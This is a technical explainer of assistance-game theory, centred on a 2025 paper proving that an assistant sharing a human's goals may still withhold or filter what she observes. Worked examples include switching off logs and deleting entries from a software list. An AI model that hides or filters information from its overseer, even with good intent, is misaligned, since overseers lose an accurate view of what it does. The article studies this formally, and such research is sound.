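# Partially observable assistance games and why a helpful assistant may hide information from the human

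## Assistance games in which the human also sees only part of the world

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work toward one goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so the assistant has no separate interests. The reward depends on a parameter, θ (theta), that represents the person's preferences. The assistant starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, so to earn reward it has to learn what the person wants by watching what she does or by asking. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use the model to study how an assistant with the right motives would behave.

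In early assistance games, both players see the whole state of the world. In a partially observable assistance game (POAG), either player may see only part of it. The human may see a summary instead of the documents, or a dashboard instead of the machine. The assistant's actions can affect what she sees, so it could keep information from her, which was impossible in the earlier games. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant that fully shares her goals would sometimes do this, even when she plays optimally.

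### From hidden goals to hidden states

The idea of an assistant that has to work out its user's goal is older than the term "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; first version 2007) builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the world is in some state, somebody acts, the world moves at random to a new state, and a reward follows. In the paper's "hidden-goal" version, the assistant sees the state and everything the user does, but not her goal, such as the dish she is cooking or the folder she is looking for on her computer. The user follows a fixed policy (a rule that maps what a player has seen and done so far to its next action), so mathematically she is part of the environment rather than a player. This suits software that offers shortcuts to folders, but it cannot represent a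 person who behaves differently because she knows that the assistant is trying to learn from her.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the human a player in the game. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour by assuming that she acts as well as she can. They saw two flaws in using it for assistance. First, a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee ends up wanting coffee itself. Having the robot share her reward fixes this, because the robot then aims for her to get coffee. Second, efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach the robot what she wants.

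In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies, then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of a single kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If she makes two paperclips, which she likes best, and the robot takes this as a signal to make 90 more, the total reward is 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If she makes one of each and the robot takes this as a signal to make 50 of each, the total is 1 + 50 = 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own work to teach the robot, and the total rises by more than 3. The rules don't require her to teach. She does so because she and the robot share a reward and θ is the only thing the robot cannot see.

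In that game both players observe the current state at every step, and each sees what the other does. Shah, Freire and colleagues, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), defined assistance games loosely enough to allow partial observation but did not study its consequences. Emmons and colleagues did, in a December 2024 preprint that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. A Berkeley dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, uses the same game to study whether an assistant will let a person switch it off. Full observation is still common in the field. The game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, has states, actions, a reward parameter and a prior, but no separate observations for either player.

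### The pieces of the game

A POAG has these parts. The superscripts H and A mark the human and the assistant.

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^A$ are the actions open to each player.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the players take those two actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive. Only the human observes θ, and it stays the same throughout the game.
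- $\Omega^H$ and $\Omega^A$ are the observations each player might receive.
- $O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$ is the probability that the human observes $o^H$ while the assistant observes $o^A$, given the state the world has just reached and the actions that led there.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, the distribution from which chance draws the starting state and θ.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

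The 2016 game has all of these components except the observation sets and $O$. The distribution $O$ depends on the assistant's action $a^A$, so the assistant can influence what the human sees. Two actions can have the same effect on the world but leave her with different observations. $O$ is also a joint distribution over both players' observations, so it can describe players who read the same log file and always see the same thing, or players with separate sensors that may disagree.

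Since neither player can count on seeing the state, a policy in a POAG has to work from a history. At each step the human chooses on the basis of everything she has observed and done so far, along with θ, which she knows from the start. The assistant chooses on the basis of its own observations and actions. Write $r_t$ for the reward that both players receive at step $t$. Any pair of policies then yields an expected total reward, which is the average of

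$$r_0+\gamma\, r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$$

over the prior and all the chance events in the game.

A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is held fixed. An *optimal policy pair* is a human policy and an assistant policy that together achieve the highest expected shared reward. Each policy in an optimal pair is a best response to the other, but two policies can be best responses to each other without being optimal, as the example below shows. A game can also have several optimal pairs, because the players can settle on different conventions for the same message. Playing an optimal pair is therefore demanding for a real person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair in the simpler game as the best the two players can do if they can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ.

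*Private information* is something one player observes that cannot be worked out from the other player's observations. Emmons and colleagues define the assistant as having no private information if there is a function $f$ with $f(o^H) = o^A$ in every situation that can arise, so the human's observations always determine the assistant's. The human may still see much more than the assistant.

### An installation with the logs switched off

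Emmons and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. An assistant has to install CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets programs run on graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is off by default. It can attempt the installation with logging off, or switch logging on first. The installation succeeds half the time either way. The attempt produces an empty observation if logging is off and a message reporting success or failure if it is on.

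The human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment earns +1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it is not. Doing nothing earns 0.

Under the definition, the relevant states are "installed" and "not installed", and each has a transition probability of one half whichever action the assistant takes. The human's observation set contains the empty message, the success message and the failure message. The reward parameter is not needed because the example has only one set of payoffs, so the assistant has nothing to learn about what the human wants. If the assistant sees only the log that she sees, it has no private information.

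With logging off, she must decide without knowing whether the installation succeeded. Running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and the pair gets 0. With logging on, she runs the experiment after a success message and does nothing after a failure message, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. In the optimal policy pair, the assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failed installations to her. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant without private information never needs to withhold observations to reach the best outcome.

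The log is valuable only because it can change her decision. Let the installation succeed with probability $p$. Running the experiment without the log is worth $3p - 2$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. Below that point, she would never run the experiment without the log, so the log is worth $p$. Above it, she would always run the experiment and sometimes lose 2, so the log is worth $2(1 - p)$. The log is worth most at $p = 2/3$, where she is indifferent between running the experiment and not running it, and nothing when the installation always works or always fails.

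The same example shows that two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. Suppose the human never runs the experiment, whatever she reads. The assistant then gains nothing by switching logging on, so leaving it off is a best response. If the assistant never switches logging on, doing nothing is also a best response for the human. Neither player can improve the outcome alone, so they can stay at 0 even though they share a goal and could get 0.5 by changing together.

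### How hard these games are to solve

The logging example can be solved by hand, but finding an optimal policy pair for a POAG is very hard in general. For one decision-maker who sees the full state, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description, which counts as tractable. For one decision-maker with a partial view (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP), the problem is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe, without proof, that no polynomial-time method exists. A POAG has two decision-makers with separate partial views. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; first published in 2000) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for two or more such players over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time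 solution, and solving them exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. In the puzzle, a square grid must be filled with tiles so that neighbours always match. A grid about a million squares on a side has about a trillion squares, but its width can be written in twenty binary digits, so the description of the puzzle stays short. In the game, chance picks two squares, bit by bit, over some eighty steps, and shows one to each player. Each player then names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other has. If the two squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if they are neighbours and the tiles clash, both players lose a point. There is a similar penalty for a wrong tile in the corner. The players can be sure of never losing only if they both follow the same complete and valid tiling, so a perfect policy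 pair exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem is hard because each player has to plan for everything the other might have seen.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players see and who, before each move, gives the human a table listing the action to take for each θ. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. The number of possible tables still grows exponentially with the number of possible θ values. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that exponential factor by using the fact that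 the human knows everything. Later work has addressed larger problems, and the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) has roughly $10^{400}$ possible reward parameters.

In a POAG both players may collect private observations at every step, so the coordinator's table would need a row for every history a player might have had. If the players told each other everything, the game would reduce to a POMDP, and Emmons and colleagues see this as a reason to let them communicate. They do not think the hardness result undermines their theorems, which describe when an incentive to withhold information exists, not how to compute a policy. They point out that it is easy to build environments where good withholding policies are harder to find than good open ones, and equally easy to build environments where the reverse is true. They accept that their claims become less definite where nobody can compute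 an optimal policy.

Learning methods with proven guarantees now exist for one restricted kind of assistance game. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play the same short game over $T$ rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference θ, which may differ from the last round's, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. They start with no shared language, so the human has to choose actions that both earn reward and give the assistant information, while the assistant learns what her actions mean.

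The number of possible policy pairs is exponential in the size of the game. But once the assistant has fixed a reply to each human action, the human only has to pick the action whose reply suits her best that day. The remaining problem is to choose a good set of replies, and each reply added helps less the larger the set already is. Known methods for problems with diminishing returns achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value. The human's algorithm changes its plan only rarely, and the assistant's algorithm can adapt to occasional changes.

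Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall against 63% of the value of the best policy pair in hindsight grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore falls to a tenth when the number of rounds increases ten-thousandfold. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human signal a new assistant policy through a sequence of actions, the total grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$, and the same increase in rounds reduces the per-round bound to a hundredth. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

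These guarantees depend on the human being fully informed. She sees everything in each round, no state carries over to the next, and the assistant has no information that she lacks. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case in which the assistant also has private information.

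## What counts as interfering with an observation

In the CUDA example, a log that reports success or failure obviously holds more information than an empty one. The comparison is less obvious when the choice is between a reliable answer to one question and an unreliable answer to another. To define interference, Emmons and colleagues needed a general rule for when one observation holds less information than another. They used one that the statistician David Blackwell developed around 1950.

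### Comparing two signals

In Blackwell's theory, a signal is any source of readings whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. Thermometers and log files are both signals. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) ranked two signals by whether someone could use a reading from one to simulate a reading from the other.

Suppose the installation again succeeds half the time, but the log's message is now right only 90% of the time, whether or not CUDA is installed. On another machine, a fault flips a quarter of the same messages at random, so its log is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Someone who has the 90% log can simulate the 70% log by flipping a quarter of its messages at random, without knowing whether the installation worked.

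She can't fake the 90% log from the 70% log. She would have to leave a "success" message alone with probability x and change a "failure" message to "success" with probability y. To match the 90% log, she would need 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.9 when CUDA is there and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.1 when it isn't. The only solution is x = 1.5 and y = −0.5, which aren't valid probabilities. The 90% log is therefore *more informative* than the 70% log.

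For the general definition, write a signal as a table P with one row for each state and one column for each possible reading, so that every row adds up to 1. A random scrambling is a table M with one row for each original reading, which gives the probabilities of the readings that may replace it. A signal Q is at most as informative as P if some M satisfies

$$PM = Q.$$

Economists call M a *garbling*, and Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, stresses that it must not depend on the state. Otherwise, a person could turn a coin toss into a perfect log by writing "success" whenever the installation worked and "failure" whenever it did not, which only someone who already knew the answer could do. Emmons and colleagues keep the requirement for the same reason, since their human sees only part of the world and must be able to do the scrambling without knowing which state she is in.

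The higher-ranked signal also never leaves her worse off. If Q is a garbling of P, a person with P can scramble the reading herself and act exactly as she would have on Q. In the installation example, where the payoffs are +1 and −2, a person with the 90% log runs the experiment after a "success" message and gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. That message appears half the time, so the log is worth 0.35, compared with 0.05 for the 70% log.

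The converse, which is harder to prove, is also true. If P is at least as useful as Q to everyone in every possible decision, then Q is a garbling of P. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951 but did not know whether it held in general. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the result for signals with finitely many readings and gave a new proof without that restriction.

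Börgers proves the converse with a game. A challenger creates a decision problem by assigning a loss between 0 and 1 to every combination of a state and a reading from Q. A defender picks a scrambling M and tries to keep the total loss under PM no higher than under Q. If P is at least as good as Q in every decision, a single M succeeds against every choice of losses. Suppose that under this M some reading were more likely in some state than it is under Q. The challenger could then assign a loss of 1 to that combination and 0 to all others, and the defender would fail. So no entry in PM is larger than the matching entry in Q, and since each row of both tables adds up to 1, the tables are identical.

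### Signals that have no ranking

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose the human could run a self-test instead of reading the 90% log. The self-test always passes if CUDA is installed and fails half the time if it isn't. If the test fails, she knows that the installation did not work, but if it passes, she believes with probability two thirds that it did.

The log is worth 0.35 for the decision about the experiment. The self-test is worth nothing for that decision, because at a belief of two thirds she is indifferent between running the experiment and doing nothing. Suppose instead that she has to decide whether to wipe the machine and start again, which earns +1 if the installation failed and −10 if it worked. The log is worth nothing here, since wiping the machine earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average even after a "failure" message. The self-test fails a quarter of the time, and each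 failure lets her wipe the machine safely, so it is worth 0.25. Since each signal is worth more than the other for one of the decisions, neither can be a garbling of the other.

Blackwell gives a simple rule for comparing signals when there are two states and two readings. Starting from even odds, each signal's range runs from the lowest belief it can produce to the highest. One signal is at least as informative as another exactly when its range contains the other's. The 90% log can move her belief to 10% or 90%, and the 70% log to 30% or 70%, so the 90% log is more informative. The self-test's range is 0 to 67%, which neither contains the 90% log's range nor lies inside it, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

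In such cases, the signal that carries more bits of information is not always more useful. At even odds, the 90% log carries about 0.53 bits about the installation and the self-test about 0.31, yet the self-test is better for deciding whether to wipe the machine. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives a new example of a pair of signals in which one carries at least as much information as the other, whatever the probabilities of the states, but still does not rank above it in the Blackwell order.

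With three states, a ranking of tests is even easier to break. Suppose the installation may have failed, half worked or fully worked, each equally likely. A sharp test passes with probability 0, ½ and 1 in those three states, and a weak test passes with probability 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. Blackwell's example, with these numbers filled in, shows that the sharp test does not outrank even the weak one. Whether the sharp test passes or fails, her belief that the installation half worked stays at one third. The weak test moves that belief very slightly, so it is more useful to someone who cares only whether the installation half worked.

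Looser rankings cover more pairs of signals. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that the Lehmann order lets the noise vary with the state within limits, but this order applies only to decisions in which higher actions suit higher states. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) develops an order that, with two states, depends only on the most extreme beliefs a signal can produce. That order ranks a log that is blank 99 times in 100 and otherwise perfectly accurate above the 90% log, although for the decision about the experiment the mostly blank log is worth 0.005 and the 90% log is worth 0.35.

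Blackwell's ranking suits an assistance game because the assistant doesn't know what the human wants and can't always tell which decisions she cares about. When one signal outranks another in Blackwell's sense, it is at least as useful for every decision. But the definition misses some harmful swaps. If the assistant replaces the 90% log with the self-test just before she decides about the experiment, she is 0.35 worse off, yet Blackwell's theory doesn't rank the self-test below the log.

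### Interference by a single action

Emmons and colleagues define interference first for single actions. An assistant action $\hat{a}^A$ is *observation-interfering* if some other available action $a^A$ meets these conditions:

- it has the same effect on how the state of the world changes;
- it brings the same immediate reward;
- for every action $a^H$ that the human might take, the signal $O^H(\cdot \mid s', a^H, a^A)$ that she receives about the new state $s'$ is more informative than $O^H(\cdot \mid s', a^H, \hat{a}^A)$.

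$O^H$ is the human's marginal of the observation distribution $O$. Attempting the installation with logging off meets the definition for two reasons. Switching logging on first gives the same 50% chance of success and the same immediate reward of zero, and an empty log is a garbling of an accurate one, since erasing the accurate log's message produces it.

Interference depends on what the human could learn if she knew which action the assistant had taken. Suppose the assistant can rewrite an accurate log by swapping "success" and "failure" throughout. This is not interference, because anyone who knows about the swap can undo it, so the swapped log is as informative as the original. A human who took the swapped log at face value would still run the experiment only after failed installations and lose 1 on average. Unlike interference, deception also depends on what she ends up believing, as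 a later section discusses.

The definition requires the signal to be more informative for every human action because the human may act at the same moment as the assistant, and what she sees can depend on both actions. If switching logging on gave her a more informative signal only when she had a terminal open, and an equally informative one otherwise, leaving it off would not count as interference.

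A policy *interferes with observations at the action level* if it might take an interfering action after at least one history, even an unlikely one.

### When informing the human has a price

The requirements about the state and the reward separate interference from ordinary trade-offs. An assistant often cannot inform the human without some drawback. The surest way to show that a backup works is to restore it, which may take the server offline for an hour. A monitoring tool may slow down the program it monitors. In such cases the assistant has to weigh what the human would learn against the drawbacks of informing her, and Emmons and colleagues don't want to count every decision not to inform her as interference.

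In the installation example, suppose that switching logging on costs c, perhaps because the human pays for the disk space the logs fill. An accurate log is worth 0.5 to the pair, so the assistant should switch logging on if c is below 0.5 and leave it off if c is above 0.5. If c = 0.6, leaving logging off does not count as interference, because the two actions bring different immediate rewards.

The verdict is the same at c = 0.1, where leaving the log off lowers the pair's average payoff by 0.4. No optimal assistant would follow such a bad policy, but it shows how narrow the definition is. If informing the human carries a penalty of even one millionth, hiding the information doesn't count as interference, and in practice almost every way of informing someone takes a little time or money. Interference in the exact sense is therefore an idealised case, in which hiding something saves nothing.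 This case is useful for theory because it rules out the usual excuse for keeping quiet, that telling her would take too much time or money.

### Interference by a whole policy

When the human judges a single action, she knows what the assistant did but not why. If she also knows the assistant's policy, she knows what the assistant must have observed to act as it did.

Emmons and colleagues therefore give another definition, which compares rules for acting. The assistant's policy up to step t *interferes with observations at the policy level* if the assistant could replace its rule for step t with another that has the same effect on the state and on immediate reward but gives the human a more informative next observation. This has to hold whatever policy the human follows. The comparison covers all the states that could arise at that point and assumes that the human uses the assistant's rule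 to interpret what she sees.

The mathematical change is small. For a single action a, the probability that she sees o in state s′ is $O^H(o \mid s', a)$, leaving out her own action to keep the notation short. For a policy, the probability is

$$\sum_{a} \Pr(a \mid s')\, O^H(o \mid s', a).$$

The weights Pr(a | s′) can differ from state to state, because the assistant chooses its action based on its own observations, which depend on the state. By contrast, a garbling has to scramble each reading the same way in every state. So even if every action in a policy would destroy information on its own, the policy can still give the human more information than she would get if the assistant left her observation alone. The filtered list of software versions in the next section is an example.

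### A thermometer and a locked door

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the difference with a crude thermometer. The thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold, and between 0 and 40 when it is warm, so the human can learn only whether it is cold or warm. The assistant has hints about the real temperature and can replace the reading with any number.

Each replacement is interference at the action level. If the human knows only that the assistant set the display to 12, she learns nothing about the temperature, because the display would read 12 in any weather. She could have learned whether it was warm from the original reading. But if she knows that the assistant's rule is to display its best estimate of the temperature, she can infer from a 12 that it is probably about 12 degrees. If the assistant's hints are good enough, she is better informed than she would be by the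 original reading. The policy-level definition is therefore sensible here, while the action-level definition doesn't account for the purpose of the replacements.

Emmons and colleagues say only that displaying the estimate may be free of policy-level interference. One possible problem is that a single number can hide how sure the assistant is. An estimate of 5 could come from a precise measurement of 5 degrees, or from hints that leave −10 and 20 equally likely. If the assistant used the decimal places to show which it was, she would learn more, so displaying the plain estimate is interference compared with that rule. Someone who didn't know the rule, though, would read the decimals as part of the temperature. Policy-level verdicts assume that she knows it.

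In the other example, the assistant knows that a door is locked. If it tries the handle where the human can see, she learns that the door is locked, and the world doesn't change. If it leaves the handle alone, the world doesn't change either, but she learns less, so this counts as interference under the policy-level definition.

Leaving the door alone is interference under the policy-level definition but not under the action-level one. Trying the handle and standing still are not equivalent actions in general, because trying the handle opens the door if it is unlocked. They become equivalent only under a rule by which the assistant tries doors it knows to be locked, and only the policy-level definition involves comparing rules. The definitions also differ on overwriting the thermometer, which is interference only under the action-level definition.

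Emmons and colleagues use the door to show that their definition covers physical actions as well as edits to a screen, and they don't treat the verdict as a mistake. It is a strange use of the word "interfering", since the assistant has not touched anything the human sees. By this standard, an assistant interferes whenever it fails to demonstrate something it knows and could have demonstrated without losing any reward. "Withholding" describes this better. The verdict also depends on the assumption that trying the handle doesn't lower the reward. If the few seconds it takes do matter, the two rules bring different rewards and the assistant may walk past the door.

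### Three defects that the authors accept

In an appendix, Emmons and colleagues list cases in which their definitions give the wrong answer. They call these defects minor because none of them changes the main ideas or results.

One defect of the definitions is that they ignore what the human already knows. Suppose she has seen which version of Linux a machine runs and knows that it won't change. If the assistant stops her from seeing the version number again, this may count as interference, although she loses nothing. The definitions can also miss a real loss. Suppose she is about to see something new and useful, and the assistant can replace it with the Linux version but can't show her both. The two signals concern different things, so neither is a garbling of the other, and the replacement doesn't count as interference even though she loses useful information and sees only what she already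 knew.

A result in Blackwell's 1951 paper helps show how far this defect extends. If one signal is at least as informative as another, it remains so after a person adds the same independent evidence to both. In a POAG, given both players' actions, the human's new observation depends only on the state just reached, so her earlier observations count as independent evidence. Her existing knowledge therefore cannot reverse a ranking between two actions. It can make two signals equally informative, as with the repeated version number, or create a ranking where there was none, as with the replacement.

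That argument holds only for single actions. Under a whole policy, the assistant's choice may depend on things linked to what the human saw earlier, in which case the new observation is not independent evidence. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, worked out when one signal is better than another whatever other information a person has. Every reading of the better signal must either reveal the state or determine what the other signal would have shown. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, found a matching condition for information that arrives over time.

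These stricter tests would not fix the Linux case, because they allow for anything the human might know, and the trouble comes from one thing she does know. A fix would have to compare the two observations when each is combined with everything she has seen so far. In Börgers's terms, one signal makes another *redundant* if a person who has both can do no better, in any decision, than a person who has only the first. Emmons and colleagues decided against such a fix because the definition would then have to account for the assistant's beliefs about what the human has seen. None of their examples of interference involves redundant observations.

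Another defect of the action-level definition is that it compares an action only with other single actions, not with mixtures of them. Suppose the assistant can send a job to machine 1 or machine 2 and log where it went, or let a hidden device pick a machine at random and log nothing. Using the device hides information for no reason, since the assistant could choose the machine by tossing a coin and log the result. But the definition doesn't count using the device as interference, because neither of the other two actions has the same effect on the world. Only a coin toss between them does. Emmons and colleagues note that the definition could easily allow mixtures and that this would change none of their results. The policy-level definition already allows this comparison, because a policy can toss a coin.

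The last defect is that interference requires a better signal for every action the human might take, including actions no sensible person would choose. If the human in the installation example can unplug her monitor while the assistant works, leaving the log off no longer counts as interference. With the monitor unplugged, she sees nothing whether logging is on or off, so switching it on does not produce a more informative signal for that action. The policy-level definition has the same weakness because it covers every human policy. Emmons and colleagues would like to assume some rationality on the human's part, but they don't see which restriction on her actions is right. They also write that they cannot imagine a refinement that would have little impact on their results. This must be a slip, since it contradicts their reason for calling the defects minor.

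The label "interference" is fair for the paper's purposes. The proofs that an assistant can do without interference rely on a human who receives the richer signal, scrambles it in her head and acts as she would have acted on the poorer one. This works as long as the signal is richer for the actions she actually takes. The paper's examples in which interference is necessary involve no repeated observations and no pointless moves. The defects in the definitions would matter much more in an audit of a working assistant. An auditor who applied the definitions literally would pass an assistant that hid a new warning under a familiar version number, or one that switched off the logs of anybody able to unplug a monitor.

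## Hiding information to pass on what the assistant knows

An assistant that shares the human's goals can have reason to hide information from her even when hiding it saves nothing. It is a theorem that free information cannot make a competent person who decides alone worse off, but only part of this theorem carries over to assistance games. The rest fails when the assistant knows something the human doesn't and can tell her only by changing what she sees.

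### Free information and a single decision-maker

Suppose a person chooses an action $a$ that earns $u(s,a)$ if the world is in state $s$, which has probability $p(s)$. Before choosing, she sees a reading $o$ from a signal $P$. If she picks the best action for each reading, the signal is worth

$$V(P)=\sum_o \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,P(o\mid s)\,u(s,a).$$

Now replace $P$ with a garbling of it, $Q = PM$, which turns each reading $o$ into some reading $q$ with probability $M(q \mid o)$. Then

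$$V(Q)=\sum_q \max_a \sum_o M(q\mid o)\sum_s p(s)P(o\mid s)u(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_q\sum_o M(q\mid o)\,\max_a\sum_s p(s)P(o\mid s)u(s,a)=V(P).$$

On the left she has to pick one action for all the original readings that could have produced $q$, while on the right she can pick a separate action for each reading, which is at least as good. The last step holds because the probabilities $M(q \mid o)$ add up to 1 over $q$ for each $o$. Having no signal is the extreme case of garbling, where every reading becomes the same blank, so free information never lowers the value of her best decision.

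The proof assumes that she chooses optimally and that observing the signal doesn't itself reduce her payoff. It also assumes that the rest of the world behaves the same way whether or not she has the signal, which may not hold when there is another player.

### When the assistant knows nothing extra

Emmons and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that every POAG in which the assistant has no private information has at least one optimal policy pair without action-level interference. In the logging example, switching logging on was strictly better than leaving it off, but the theorem also covers cases where the log makes no difference. Suppose the experiment earns +1 even without CUDA, because it can run on the ordinary processor. Leaving logging off and running the experiment is then an optimal pair, even though the assistant interferes in it. The theorem allows such pairs but guarantees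 that another pair does equally well without interference. Here, the assistant can switch logging on while the human runs the experiment whatever the log shows.

In the proof sketch, the human does the garbling in her head, so the assistant doesn't have to interfere with her observations. Because the players share a reward and forget nothing, some optimal pair of policies involves no randomness. If the assistant takes an interfering action in that pair, it can take the equivalent but more informative action instead. The human then garbles the richer signal herself and acts on the result as she did before. Her actions have the same probabilities as before, so the expected total reward is the same.

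This argument requires the human to know when to garble. The assistant's choice depends on what it has observed, and when the assistant has no private information, she can infer this from her own observations. Because the assistant's policy is deterministic, she can then work out at every step whether the old policy would have interfered. If the assistant had seen something she had not, she could not do this, and the argument would fail.

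A random garbling causes another difficulty. With the earlier log that is right 90% of the time, she can imitate a 70% log by flipping a quarter of the messages. Suppose that under the old pair she had only the 70% log. After a "success" message she ran the experiment on Monday and kept the machine on Tuesday, and after a "failure" message she skipped the experiment and wiped the machine. If she now decides at random whether to flip the message on Monday, and decides again on Tuesday, she may run the experiment and then wipe the machine, which she never did under the old pair. To avoid this, she has to remember Monday's draw, but a policy in a POAG depends only on past observations and actions, so it has nowhere to store the draw.

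Emmons and colleagues handle this with a lemma about policies that have an internal memory. Let $h$ be everything the player has observed and done, and let $v$ be the content of the memory. For any policy $\pi$ that uses the memory, they define one that does not:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{v}P(v\mid \pi,h)\,\pi(a\mid v,h).$$

At each step the player works out how likely the memory is to contain each message, given $h$, and draws an action with the corresponding probabilities. Suppose the 90% log reads "success" on Monday. She would have kept that message with probability three quarters, so she runs the experiment with probability three quarters. On Tuesday she looks back at what she did. If she ran the experiment, the imaginary message must have been "success", so she keeps the machine. If she didn't, she wipes it. If she would have done the same thing on Monday whatever the draw, her action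 doesn't tell her what the draw was, but she can safely draw again on Tuesday because nothing on Monday depended on the old one.

The two policies produce each history with the same probability. Emmons and colleagues show this one step at a time, using the fact that once the player's observations and actions are known, the state of the world gives no further evidence about the memory.

The sketch assumes that the swap doesn't change what the *assistant* sees, but the definition of interference doesn't ensure this. Suppose one of two servers has crashed, with equal chances, and the assistant has to restart the right one at its next move. One diagnostic tool shows both players which server crashed. Another shows only the human which server crashed and when. The human sees everything the assistant sees, so the assistant has no private information. Using the shared tool counts as interference,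 because the other tool gives her more information and has the same effect on the servers. But the assistant always restarts the right server if the shared tool is used. Otherwise it has to guess, because it must act before she can tell it anything. Every optimal pair therefore uses the shared tool, so the theorem is false as worded.

The theorem holds if we further require that the replacement action leave the assistant's own observations unchanged and that the human's garbling not affect what she knows about them. This requirement is mild, but it excludes cases where the assistant must choose between a view it shares with the human and a better view that only the human gets.

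### A list with entries removed

Emmons and colleagues use another software example for the case where the assistant does know something extra. The human has typed a command that lists the versions of CUDA she can install. There are ten versions, of which only some are available and only some are compatible with the other software on the machine. She sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can remove entries from the list before it reaches her, but it cannot add entries or write her a note.

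She then tries to install one version. Both players get 1 if that version is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. The situation is drawn uniformly at random from those in which at least one version is both available and compatible.

The assistant has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ actions, one for each set of entries it could remove. Every action except removing nothing interferes at the action level, because it gives the human a garbling of the full list. If she knows which entries the assistant deletes, she can delete them from the full list herself.

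With two versions, it is possible to go through every case. Each version is available or not and compatible or not, which makes 16 combinations. Nine of them contain no usable version, so seven equally likely states remain:

- Both versions are available in three states. Version 1 alone is compatible in one, version 2 alone in another, and both are in the third.
- Only version 1 is available in two states. Version 1 must then be compatible, and version 2 may or may not be.
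- Only version 2 is available in two states, which mirror the previous pair.

If the assistant shows her every available version, she succeeds in the four states with only one version by installing it. In the three states with two versions, she cannot tell them apart. If she always picks version 1, she succeeds in two of those three states, and so in six of the seven overall. If the assistant instead removes the incompatible versions, at least one version always remains and every remaining version is usable, so she succeeds in all seven states.

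The gap is much wider with ten versions. There are $4^{10} - 3^{10} = 989{,}527$ possible states. The full list can take $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ forms, and for each form the version she picks is compatible in $2^9 = 512$ of the possible compatibility patterns. With the full list she therefore succeeds in $1{,}023 \times 512 = 523{,}776$ states, or about 53%. With the filtered list she still succeeds in every state.

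### No open policy does as well

Emmons and colleagues use this example to prove their Proposition 4.4, that there is a POAG in which the assistant interferes at the action level in every optimal policy pair. They note that the filter earns 1, the maximum possible, and that an assistant that never interferes must always show the full list. The printed proof doesn't establish that showing the full list always earns less than 1, but this step is easy to supply.

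Take two states in which versions 1 and 2 are available and no others are. In one of them only version 1 is compatible, and in the other only version 2 is. The human sees the same full list in both, so she installs version 1 with the same probability $q$ in both. She installs version 2 with probability at most $1-q$. Averaged over the two states, which are equally likely, her chance of success is at most

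$$\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(1-q)=\tfrac12.$$

Both states can occur, so her expected reward with the full list is below 1 whatever policy she follows. Filtering the list gives an expected reward of 1, so no optimal policy pair leaves the list unchanged.

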